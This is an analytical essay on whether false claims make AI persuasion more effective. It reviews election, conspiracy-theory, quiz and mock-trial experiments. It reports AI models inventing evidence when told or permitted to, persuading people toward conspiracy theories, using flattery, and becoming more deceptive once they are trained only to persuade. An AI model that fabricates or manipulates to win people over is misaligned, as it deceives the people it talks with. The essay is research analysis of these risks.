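The right-leaning advocate gained slightly more votes in Canada and fewer in the United States and Poland, but the intervals overlap in all three countries. The shifts in candidate preference were also similar for the two candidates in Canada and Poland. One referee described the general finding as a lack of correlation between accuracy and persuasive success.

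This makes it less likely that false claims were far more persuasive than true ones, but the comparison doesn't hold anything else fixed. The candidates differed in their records, their policies and what voters already knew about them. A model may also make more false claims when it has less good evidence to draw on. If the true arguments for one candidate were weaker, and the model fully compensated with false claims that were stronger than the true ones available, the two advocates would be equally persuasive even though one of them benefited from false claims.

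The same referee asked the researchers to settle the matter by deliberately adding or removing misinformation. The experiments they added in Canada and Poland tested other things, such as the effects of using facts at all and of tailoring arguments to the person. They did not test whether the accuracy of the facts affected persuasion.

### What deletion and replacement would cost

We can use these results to estimate how removing false claims would differ from replacing them with true ones in the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, which had 6.75 false claims per conversation and an effect of 15.9 points. The calculation is only an illustration, because it applies average relationships to unusually persuasive conversations.

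In the earlier estimates, deleting the false claims reduces the persuasive effect by 2.0 points on a straight line (0.30 points per claim) and by 1.3 points on a logarithmic curve, whose shape comes from the later study with different models. Both estimates assume that true and false claims are equally persuasive, so b is zero and replacing the false claims with true ones doesn't reduce the effect. The estimates change if we use the coefficients from the 2025 regressions instead.

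| Assumption | Effect of deleting 6.75 false claims | Effect of replacing them with true ones |
|---|---|---|
| All claims equal, straight line | −2.0 points | 0 |
| All claims equal, logarithmic curve | −1.3 points | 0 |
| Coefficients from the second experiment | −0.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Coefficients from the third experiment | −0.1 points | +2.0 points |

The coefficients from the second and third experiments imply that false claims took the place of true ones that would have been more persuasive. A developer who wanted only to persuade people would then have a reason to make the model more accurate, provided that the model could find enough true claims. In the second experiment, the upper limit of b is 0.18, which is the least favorable case for accuracy. At that value, replacing the 6.75 false claims with true ones would reduce the effect by 1.2 points, or about 8 percent.

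The same arithmetic shows how much false claims could have contributed to the larger effect in these conditions. Compared with the average condition, the effect was 6.5 points larger, and each conversation had about 11 more true claims and six more false ones. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional true claims account for 3.3 points of the increase and the additional false claims for 1.8, which leaves 1.4 for everything else. The false claims would then have contributed to the increase, but if b is zero, six more true claims in place of the false ones would have added the same 1.8 points.

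### Prompts and training change more than the claims

All of these coefficients depend on the number of claims being the main difference between conditions, which it often was not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for how strongly each persuasion strategy was present. For every prompt, the strategy the model was told to use received the highest average score. A model with the storytelling prompt told stories and one with the moral reframing prompt appealed to people's values, so changing the prompt changed the style of argument as well as the number of claims.

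One training method provides an even clearer example. A second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the system sent the one it rated highest. With the open models in the second experiment, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 points of the gain. Something else about the selected replies probably caused most of the rest. The method also raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, so a regression could attribute part of the gain to false claims even if they contributed nothing to it.

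The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between all their conditions, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own training. Any other cause of the variation that tends to occur in the same conditions as false claims will make b too high or too low. The relationship between the number of claims and persuasion across prompts is also uncertain, because the correlation is 0.77 with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

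Some checks make it more plausible that the total number of claims itself affects persuasion, which supports c. The pattern was the same when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues replaced the number of claims with people's own ratings of how much they had learned. In the later study, AI and human persuaders who made the same number of claims were about equally persuasive, although they wrote very differently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether confident language could explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for this did not reduce its advantage. These checks provide much less evidence about b, because none of them separates true claims from false ones.

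### False claims and total claims rise together

A regression can separate the two counts only if the share of false claims varies. Suppose that the share is always s, so that the number of false claims is s times the total N. The equation becomes:

```
effect = a + (b × s + c) × N
```

The data would then determine only the sum b × s + c. With a share of 30 percent, this sum is the same in both versions of the railway example, since 0 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.4 in the first and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.4 in the second. Collecting more conversations would not help, because each would fit both versions equally well.

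In the real data, the share of inaccurate claims varies, but usually something else varies with it. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 38 percent of them were inaccurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 22 percent were inaccurate. The information prompt therefore raised the number of false claims per conversation from about two to nine or ten and roughly doubled the number of true ones.

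Comparing models gives more variation in accuracy, but the models differ in many other ways. In the third experiment, persuasion rose as accuracy fell across three of the four models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 89 percent of its claims rated accurate and moved people by 8.6 points. The figures were 81 percent and 10.5 points for GPT-4.5, and 76 percent and 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Grok-3 was the least accurate, at 69 percent, but moved people by only 9.1 points. With only four models, including or leaving out one can change the conclusion about whether false claims are more persuasive.

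A change in accuracy without a change in persuasion can also be uninformative. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and the persuasive effect did not change significantly (+0.26 points). This is weak evidence that false claims don't matter, because in a conversation with about six claims, a 4.9-point rise in accuracy means only about 0.3 fewer false claims. Even if each false claim added 0.5 points to the persuasive effect, that reduction would have lowered the effect by only 0.15 points, which is too small for the experiment to detect.

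### Errors in scoring the claims

A language model judges which claims are false, and its mistakes affect b in different ways. Suppose that in every condition this scorer accepts 20 percent of false claims as true and marks 10 percent of true claims as false. If a conversation has ten false claims, the scorer finds eight. If all ten are replaced with true claims, it still marks one as false. The measured number falls by seven, while the real number falls by ten. If the replacement actually lowered persuasion by five points, or 0.5 per claim, the regression would show 5 / 7 = 0.71 per claim.

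Uniform mistakes of this kind therefore exaggerate b, but they can't create a difference between true and false claims where there is none. Random noise in a condition's average usually pulls b toward zero instead. This noise matters more where researchers checked few conversations. In the study with expert humans, they fact-checked between 179 and 1,717 conversations per condition.

Scoring mistakes that differ between conditions are more serious. A scorer that searches the web may struggle to confirm an obscure but correct statistic and give it a low score. If the information prompt leads a model to use more obscure statistics, the number of claims scored as false partly measures how detailed the argument was, and a persuasive effect of detail would look like an effect of falsehood.

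The check against human fact-checkers cannot rule this out. It covered messages from only one model, and the two fact-checkers differed in how closely they agreed with the scorer. The scorer's accuracy scores correlated at 0.69 with the first fact-checker's and 0.84 with the second's. Its claim counts correlated at 0.93 with the first's and 0.69 with the second's.

Even with a perfect scorer, the regression would treat all false claims alike. A slightly outdated unemployment figure and an invented study that settles the point in dispute each count as one false claim. If the invented study persuades people more than any true claim could, and the outdated figure persuades them less than the current one would have, the two differences can cancel out, leaving the average b close to zero even though some of the false claims gave the model an advantage.

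## Experiments that let or tell a model lie

The regressions used whatever false claims the models happened to make. Researchers have also deliberately varied the amount of falsehood by telling or allowing a model to invent facts.

### Telling a model to fabricate

In the second experiment of their 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model given the ordinary information prompt. This is close to the reverse of replacing false claims with true ones, because if the model makes as many claims as before, some false claims take the place of true ones.

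The share of inaccurate claims (those scoring 50 or less) rose by 2.51 percentage points (p = .006). The persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, but this change was not statistically significant (p = .157). The researchers interpret these results as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasion.

The p-value implies a 95 percent interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so a large gain from the instruction is unlikely. But the instruction added very few false claims, so even a substantial advantage for each one would have produced only a small gain. The exact number added depends on how many claims each conversation contained, which the table assumes was the same with and without the instruction.

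| Claims per conversation | Additional false claims | Largest advantage of a false claim over a true one that fits the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (the study's average condition) | 0.14 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.1 points |
| 22.5 (the most persuasive conditions) | 0.56 | 0.5 points |

The information prompt produced more claims than the other prompts, so the figure in the first row may be too low for this model. Even the figure in the last row amounts to only about one extra false claim for every two conversations.

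In the invented railway example, a false claim was 0.5 points more persuasive than a true one. That advantage would have raised the effect in this experiment by only 0.07 to 0.28 points. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a gain only if it was about 1.4 points or more, which would require each false claim to be at least 2.6 points more persuasive than a true one. If falsehood caused the measured loss of 0.73 points, each false claim would have been 1.3 to 5.2 points less persuasive than a true one. Chance, or some other effect of the instruction, is a more plausible explanation.

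The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the false claims that the model made under both prompts. The difference between the two groups would look the same whether those claims contributed a lot to persuasion or nothing.

A stronger version of this experiment would need an instruction that produced more false claims. If five claims in a ten-claim conversation changed from true to false, and each change added 0.5 points, the total effect would be 2.5 points, which an equally precise experiment would almost certainly detect. Llama may have shown only a small increase because it mostly ignored the instruction, or because it invented things that the scorer did not mark as false.

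An older result pointed the other way. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared arguments that models wrote under several prompts. The prompt that allowed the model to make up facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. People read a single written argument instead of having a conversation. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the result does not show that the invented facts made the arguments more persuasive.

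### Permission to lie about conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues produced much larger differences in how much the model said that was false. In all four experiments, the conversation opened with the participant's own description of a conspiracy theory. Participants could send up to ten messages and sent four or five on average. In three of the experiments, the researchers told the model to argue as a confident expert and build the most compelling case it could. They also allowed it to invent evidence, whether it was arguing for the theory or against it.

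Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. Study 3 added the truth constraint. Study 4 allowed lies again and used four newer models. Both versions of GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 percent of the conversations where they were supposed to.

| | GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
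| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Rise in belief after bunking (95% interval) | 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1) | 11.9 points (10.3 to 13.4) |
| Fall in belief after debunking (95% interval) | 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) | 12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0) |
| False claims when bunking | 26.5% | 22.8% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% |

These effects are changes from people's own earlier answers, and claims count as false if they scored under 40. In both studies, bunking and debunking changed belief by about the same amount, although the bunking model made more false claims. Of about 13 relevant claims per conversation, roughly three were false when the model was bunking, compared with one or two (Study 1) or fewer than one (Study 2) when it was debunking.

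Bunking and debunking argued for opposite conclusions, and nearly all of the theories were false, so their equal averages don't show that false claims persuade as well as true ones. The bunking model may have made up for weaker true evidence with stronger false claims, as the less accurate election advocates could have done. Or the false claims may have added little, and bunking may have worked because it agreed with something people already half believed.

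Debunking and bunking also changed belief in different ways, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, debunking moved 16 percent of participants by at least 40 points, while bunking moved only 7 percent that far. Bunking more often produced small changes, and it seems to have convinced many people that a theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon one.

In Study 1, people rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 on a 5-point scale) and said it told them more that was new (6.15 against 5.14 on a 10-point scale). Novelty could give invented evidence an advantage, since nobody has heard it before. However, an obscure true fact can be just as new, and people may also be more generous to a model that agrees with them.

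The percentages of false claims cover claims that support the assigned side, including statements of the theory itself. If a model states that the government faked the moon landing, that claim is false even if all the evidence around it is accurate. The model couldn't replace it with a true claim without giving up the conclusion. Part of the gap in accuracy between bunking and debunking therefore comes from the side the model was assigned, not from invented evidence.

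### More and fewer false claims on the same side

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o when both were debunking avoids this problem, because both argued for the same conclusion. The version without safeguards made false claims more than twice as often, yet it reduced belief by 12.1 points, compared with 12.9 for the standard version. Both made about the same number of relevant claims, so the standard version in effect replaced one false claim per conversation with a true one, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness.

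This is a better test of replacement than the fabrication instruction, because it changes about one whole claim per conversation instead of a fraction of one. It is still a weak test, because the interval for the difference between the two versions runs from 3.7 points in favor of the standard model to 2.2 in favor of the one without safeguards. The comparison therefore can't rule out that a false claim was up to about 2.3 points more persuasive than a true one.

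The studies also recruited their participants separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to one version or the other. The model without safeguards wrote an average of about 820 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard one. If length itself makes messages a little more persuasive, this difference could have hidden a small advantage from false claims.

When the two versions were bunking, the one without safeguards averaged about half a false claim more per conversation and was 1.7 points more persuasive, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.9. If false claims explained the whole gap, each would have to add over three points more than a true one, so other differences between the models or the samples probably matter more.

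In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy, Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, not far below the averages for all bunking conversations. Bunking evidently doesn't require many false claims. But accuracy varied within each study partly because the theories differed. A model can be both accurate and convincing when a theory has some real evidence behind it, which could hide a benefit of false claims for theories with less evidence.

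### Four newer models

Study 4 randomly assigned 1,272 people to talk with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each with its developer's default safeguards. The amount of falsehood varied greatly.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when bunking | Change in belief after bunking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points (19.9 to 26.4) |
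| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points (17.2 to 24.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points (11.1 to 21.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points (−17.4 to −10.6) |

Across all four models, the share of false claims correlates positively with the change in belief (r = 0.76). Without GPT-5.2, the correlation is negative (r = −0.83). Because the sign depends on one model, the table is weak evidence that false claims make messages either more or less persuasive.

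When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. Belief in the theory fell because people were mostly hearing a debunking, so the GPT-5.2 results don't show how persuasive an accurate case for a conspiracy theory is.

Differences in compliance also affect the results for the other three models. Suppose that whenever one of them failed to argue for the theory, belief fell by 14 points, the average for GPT-5.2. The effect in the remaining conversations would then be about 24 points for Claude, 23 for Grok and 20 for Gemini. The gap between Claude and Gemini would shrink from seven points to four because of compliance alone, with no change in how persuasive false claims are.

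The remaining gap could come from any difference between the models, such as which evidence they use and how well they respond to what a person writes. Randomly assigning people to models does not remove these differences. The Gemini results also come from more than one model, because Google upgraded it to Gemini 3.1 Pro while the researchers were collecting data.

General persuasive ability does not explain the pattern either. Gemini was the weakest of the three at bunking but the strongest at debunking, where it lowered belief by 25.3 points, compared with 18.5 for Grok and 17.1 for Claude. Gemini's false claims may have been so extreme that some people rejected them. Claude may also have been better at building a plausible case for a doubtful conclusion, which might be why it needed fewer false claims.

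The table is more informative about removing false claims. Conversations in these studies typically contained 10 to 20 relevant claims. In a conversation with 15, about 13 of Gemini's claims would have been false, yet belief rose by 16 points. That is more than standard GPT-4o achieved when about three quarters of its claims were not false. If false claims had no effect, the two remaining claims and a persuasive manner would have to account for Gemini's whole effect. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model debunk with almost no specific facts, the effect was only about a third as large.

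So these conversations would very probably have persuaded people much less without the false claims. This is evidence against a literal reading of the regression from the third 2025 experiment, in which false claims added almost nothing. The evidence is not conclusive, because Costello and colleagues did not test bunking without facts. People who were already unsure about a theory might move toward it when a model confidently supports it, whatever evidence the model offers.

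None of this shows that true claims would have been less persuasive. Study 3 comes closer to testing that, because it applies a truth constraint while keeping the model the same.

Study 4 also had participants write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rate how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, willingness to post in favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

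Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing things that might be false. If so, a message full of false claims could change someone's private belief without making them confident enough to repeat it, and the 0–100 scale would not capture all of the message's weakness. But posting in favor of a conspiracy theory may also hurt a person's reputation, even when the evidence they heard was accurate.

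### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quizzes make it easier to judge what is true because each question has a known answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when people chose the answer they were arguing for.

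People chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was right and 45.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. Part of this gap would exist without any persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Compared with that group, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, depending on which answer they argued for.

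By that measure, deception had the larger effect. But its possible effect was also larger, because a group that gets 70 percent right can lose 70 points and gain only 30. A follow-up experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 showed the same pattern.

| Model | Right answers without a persuader | Change when arguing for the right answer | As a share of the wrong answers | Change when arguing for the wrong answer | As a share of the right answers |
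|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | +12.2 points | 41% | −15.1 points | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | +8.3 points | 34% | −17.5 points | 23% |

Persuasion toward the truth has the larger effect relative to how far answers could move in each direction. Neither way of counting is obviously right, because people who get a question wrong on their own may be easier or harder to persuade than those who get it right.

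*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reduced this imbalance by using harder questions about science, logic and probability. In a preliminary test, people answered 47 percent of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Participants in the experiments discussed five of the questions with an advisor, a language model in most of the experiments, and answered them again.

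Across four experiments, the researchers found limited evidence that arguing for the truth gave an advantage. It helped only when people were already very confident in their first answer. This suggests that much of truth's apparent advantage in quizzes comes from what people know beforehand. When they know little about a question, they may be unable to tell a good argument for the right answer from a good argument for the wrong one.

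Even a perfectly balanced quiz would not isolate the effect of false claims, because assigning a wrong answer changes the conclusion as well as the claims. Suppose the question is whether a liter of water weighs more than a liter of cooking oil. It does, and a persuader assigned that answer can point out that oil floats on water. A persuader assigned the wrong answer could give a false figure for the density of oil, or could say that oil is thicker than water, which is true but misleading. If the second persuader convinces fewer people, the false figure may have been unconvincing, or people may have remembered seeing oil float.

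Conversely, in one conversation that Jones and colleagues describe, a human advisor persuaded the participant of the correct answer with mistaken reasoning. A quiz that records only which answer a persuader supported would count this as truthful persuasion.

Liu and colleagues examined the wording of the chats, not the accuracy of each claim. Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than human persuaders did. People followed Claude roughly 8 percentage points more often than they followed humans, and in a mediation analysis, these words accounted for about 1.5 of those points. The wording was not randomized, so the effect may come from something else about Claude's messages that accompanied the certainty. Still, if a model sounds equally certain about true and false answers, people lose one of the signs they might use to tell them apart.

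A quiz with several questions can also reveal that deception weakens a model's later influence, which a single conversation would hide. With each question, people became 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong answers, while their willingness to follow its right answers did not clearly change. After staying at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, people followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise.

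Jones and colleagues found less of this self-protection on their harder questions. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an advisor that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong only 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-right advisor persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive. Making false claims that nobody can check does little to reduce a persuader's influence, even after several conversations.

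### Invented evidence before an AI juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied models rewarded in training only for changing a listener's mind. The models acted as prosecutors in historical criminal cases from the Old Bailey, a London court, and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. Another language model acted as the juror and reported how likely it was to convict, so the results do not measure how people respond.

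With a juror that started out skeptical, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, raised the probability of conviction by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a separate analysis of 8,800 conversations, the juror ended up more inclined to convict when the prosecutor had used fabricated evidence, even after the researchers adjusted for the case, the prompt and the model playing the prosecutor.

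This association does not isolate the effect of the invented facts, because the main analyses did not remove them from an argument, or replace them with real evidence, and then ask the juror again. Within the same case, a more forceful argument might contain both more invented facts and better reasoning, and ordinary logical appeals were also associated with a higher probability of conviction. "Fabricated" here means that a claim had no basis in the list of evidence, which is a different standard from a low accuracy score.

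## Experiments that restrict a model to accurate claims

Telling a model to stick to the truth changed its false claims much more than telling it to fabricate, which barely increased them. In their Study 3, Costello and colleagues had 818 people talk with standard GPT-4o under the truth constraint. The model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory the person was unsure about. The set-up otherwise matched Study 2, in which the same model was allowed to lie.

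The new instruction was for the model to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the theory it was arguing for was false. It required both factual and logical accuracy. The comparison is therefore between a model allowed to lie and one forbidden to lie. A model with neither instruction might fall in between.

| | Permission to lie (Study 2) | Truth constraint (Study 3) |
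|---|---|---|
| False claims when bunking (score under 40) | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Bunking conversations in which the model argued for the theory | 97% | 85.2% |
| Rise in belief after bunking | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 12.9 points | 10.98 points |

The share of false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, while the number of claims per conversation stayed near 12. This means that true claims roughly replaced about two false ones in each conversation. That is still a small number, but it is about twice the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o when both were debunking.

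Bunking's effect was 7.35 points smaller in Study 3. The margins of error in the two studies imply an interval of roughly 4.8 to 9.9 points for that drop, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the researchers recruited the two groups of participants separately, and the people in Study 3 may have been harder to persuade. If they were, debunking's effect should have fallen too. It fell by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The drop was therefore about 5.4 points larger for bunking than for debunking, with a rough interval of 1.4 to 9.5. The change of participants may explain some of bunking's drop, but probably not most of it.

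### Weaker arguments and abandoned ones

Requiring the model to make only accurate claims could reduce the average effect, either because the model argues for the theory less persuasively or because it doesn't argue for it at all. Only a reduction of the first kind is much evidence of how persuasive the false claims were.

Costello and colleagues had a language model judge compliance from the chatbot's first reply. By that measure, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8 percent of the bunking conversations (about 60), but it complied in more than 99 percent of the debunking ones. The researchers read 60 of the non-compliant conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it introduced accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the non-compliant group (interval 7.8 to 21.0), almost the same as with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued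 against the theories it was supposed to promote.

Where the model did comply, bunking kept 64 percent of its Study 2 effect, or 0.64 × 11.9 = 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives nearly the average that the study measured:

```
0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.3 points   (measured: 4.55)
```

If the model had always complied but argued this much less persuasively, the effect would have dropped from 11.9 points to 7.6. This 4.3-point loss is 58 percent of the total drop. Non-compliance accounts for the other 3.1 points, or 42 percent.

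These shares depend somewhat on which loss we subtract first. If the complying conversations had kept their full strength, while 14.8 percent of conversations went from raising belief by 11.9 points to lowering it by 14.4, non-compliance would have reduced the average effect by 3.9 points. That would leave just under half of the drop for weaker persuasion. But this calculation attributes all of the non-compliance to the truth constraint, and GPT-4o also failed to argue for the theory in 3 percent of the Study 2 conversations. If belief fell by 14.4 points in those too, weaker persuasion accounts for between 56 and 64 percent of the drop, whichever loss we subtract first. "Somewhat over half" is a fair description, given that the figure for the non-compliant group rests on so few conversations.

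Costello and colleagues' summary of the experiment emphasizes the conversations in which GPT-4o did not comply with the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory. These conversations had a large effect for their number because each one substantially lowered belief. But GPT-4o was also less persuasive when it did argue for the conspiracy theory, and most of the loss in persuasion seems to have occurred in the conversations where it did so.

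The two groups are not cleanly separated, however. A conversation counts as compliant if the first reply argued for the theory, even if the model changed sides two replies later. A few such reversals would lower the compliant group's average and look like weaker persuasion. The language model's compliance ratings matched those of human judges only 84 percent of the time, so some conversations are probably in the wrong group.

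The two losses may also have a common cause. A model may start to argue that the moon landing was faked, look for accurate facts to support this, and find mostly facts that contradict it, leaving it with no more true claims to use. Excluding that conversation as non-compliant makes sense for measuring how well the model argued when it tried, but it also excludes the theories for which false claims were hardest to replace with equally useful true ones. For anyone who wants to stop a chatbot from promoting conspiracy theories, both losses are benefits of the instruction.

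### How much each false claim would have to be worth

In the complying conversations, true claims replaced about two false ones, and the effect fell by 4.3 points. If the replacement explains the entire drop, each false claim was about 2 points more persuasive than the true claim that replaced it. This difference is b in the regression equation.

On policy issues, an additional claim of any kind was associated with only 0.30 points, and none of the regressions gave a positive b. Here, a false claim's advantage over a true one is more than six times that 0.30 points. The two figures come from slightly different measures of persuasion, and people who are unsure to begin with may be easier to persuade. These differences could perhaps explain a twofold gap, but probably not one this large.

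The estimate that each false claim adds 2 points more than a true one is very imprecise. The margins of error in the two studies imply an interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.3 points, even before allowing for differences between the samples. If people in Study 3 were about 15 percent harder to move in either direction, which would explain the smaller debunking effect, bunking without the constraint would have raised their belief by about 10.1 points instead of 11.9. The loss in complying conversations would then be 2.5 points, and each false claim would add about 1.2 points more than a true one, which is still several times the policy figure.

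Taken at face value, a 2-point advantage for each false claim over a true one means that false claims produced most of the persuasive effect in Study 2. If only the claims moved people, and 2.85 of the 12.5 claims were false, then an effect of 11.9 points implies that each true claim added about 0.5 points and each false one about 2.5. The false claims would then account for 7.1 points, or 60 percent of the effect, although they made up less than a quarter of the claims.

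This is hard to reconcile with the other conversations Costello and colleagues collected. Bunking was nearly as effective in the most accurate quarter of Study 2 conversations as it was on average. When Gemini 3 Pro argued for conspiracy theories, about 13 of every 15 claims were false. At 2.5 points each, those claims alone would have raised belief by more than 32 points, but the actual rise was 16, or about 20 after allowing for non-compliance. Later false claims may add less than early ones, and Gemini's false claims may have been less plausible than GPT-4o's. Even so, false claims about conspiracy theories can't all add 2 points each.

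An advantage of 2 points per false claim can't hold for policy issues either. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive conversations contained about 22 claims, of which between six and seven were false, and had an effect of 15.9 points. If each false claim had a 2-point advantage, replacing them with true ones would remove about 13 points. That would leave less than 3 points for 22 true claims and everything else in the conversation, but at 0.30 points per claim, the claims alone should account for more than 6.

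The cut-off may be part of the problem. The study counts a claim as false only if it scores under 40, so a claim that scores 50 does not count even though it is half wrong. If the constraint also led the model to replace an exaggeration scoring 50 with an accurate statement scoring 90, the message may have become less persuasive without any change in the number of false claims. Dividing the whole loss by two claims would then overstate the effect of each.

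### Changes in what the model argued and how

When the conclusion is false, a false claim may well be unusually strong evidence for it, which would explain at least some of the lost 4.3 points. But GPT-4o wrote entirely new messages under the constraint, so other parts of the messages could have changed too.

One of the two missing false claims could easily be the conclusion the model was arguing for. A model that has to be truthful can't state outright that the government staged the moon landing. It can say that some of the photographs look odd, or that officials have lied about other things, and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. Without a stated conclusion, the message might be less persuasive because it argues less directly, even if the evidence is just as good.

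The model may also have hedged more. To argue accurately for a doubtful theory, it might have written "some researchers have questioned" rather than "researchers proved". Since the prompt also demanded logical accuracy, the model may have dropped arguments that leapt from a few suspicious details to a secret plot. The case for a conspiracy often depends on such leaps, which can be made without stating any false facts.

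The debunking conversations help rule out one version of this explanation, that an instruction to balance accuracy with persuasion always makes GPT-4o dull or timid. They had the same constraint, so if that were true, debunking should also have become much weaker. If the measured difference is right, the constraint weakened debunking by 1.9 points at most, and possibly not at all. But the debunking results can't rule out hedging that occurs only when the model argues for something false, which is when we would expect an honest advocate to hedge.

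Participants' opinions of the chatbot changed less than its persuasive effect did. In Study 3, they still found the bunking model slightly more informative and collaborative than the debunking one, although some of these advantages shrank. Heavy hedging would probably have made the model seem less informative, so this is mild evidence against the hedging explanation. But these ratings are a crude way to detect a few more uses of "might" and "allegedly". Comparing how often the model hedged in Studies 2 and 3 would be a better test.

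Experiments with quiz questions also suggest that whether a persuader argues for a right or wrong answer affects more than the truth of its claims. When Jones and colleagues labeled the features of their conversations, persuaders who argued for a wrong answer made more false and misleading statements, but they also acknowledged the other person's position more often. Those arguing for the right answer used more mathematics and more appeals to general principles. A model that gives up false claims while still arguing for a false conclusion has to replace them with other material, which may be more or less persuasive for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

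Models made false statements in 51 percent of the quiz conversations and misleading ones in 37 percent. In one analysis by Jones and colleagues, only flattery and misleading statements, not false ones, were associated with success once the other features were taken into account. In another analysis, only flattery was. None of these features was randomized, and misleading statements can be hard to spot, which makes the labels less reliable. Still, these results provide no evidence that a persuader loses 2 points of influence every time it replaces a lie with an accurate but misleading statement.

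The complying conversations are also a selected group. GPT-4o probably complied more readily when a theory had some real evidence behind it. We don't know how well the lying model would have done on those same theories, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

| Effect of the lying model on theories that the truthful model would not argue for | Effect on the remaining theories | Loss when the truthful model complied |
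|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 12.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 11.9 points (the average) | 11.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 16 points | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |

The first two columns always average 11.9 points across all theories, and the truthful model refused 14.8 percent of the theories. If the lying model was least effective on the theories with the least evidence, the loss among the others was larger than 4.3 points. If it was most effective there, perhaps because no facts conflicted with a persuasive story, the loss was smaller. Selection could move the estimate by about a point in either direction, but only a much more extreme pattern would eliminate the loss.

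Costello and colleagues addressed a related form of selection, in which bunking on a few favorable theories is compared with debunking on all of them. For each participant's opening message, they generated the reply the model would have given if told to argue the other side, and they kept only the conversations in which it would have argued for either side. Among these, bunking under the truth constraint moved people about 3 points less than debunking (interval 0.2 to 6.1), whereas the two were about equally effective when the model could lie. This selection therefore does not fully explain the gap.

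Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by varying tone and facts independently. A model could argue either confidently or cautiously, using either invented or accurate evidence. If confident messages were about as persuasive with accurate evidence as with invented evidence, hedging would seem to explain the loss in Study 3. If they were 4 points less persuasive with accurate evidence, the false claims would be the better explanation.

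### When the conclusion itself is false

The simplest explanation for why debunking stayed persuasive under the constraint is that the model made few false claims to begin with. In Study 2, only 4.5 percent of the debunking model's claims were false, or about 0.6 per conversation. Even if replacing each one reduced the effect by 2 points, debunking would have lost only 1.2 points. The measured loss of 1.9 points is compatible with a loss of that size or with no loss. The contrast between bunking and debunking could therefore come entirely from how many false claims each side used, even if a false claim works no better for bunking than for debunking.

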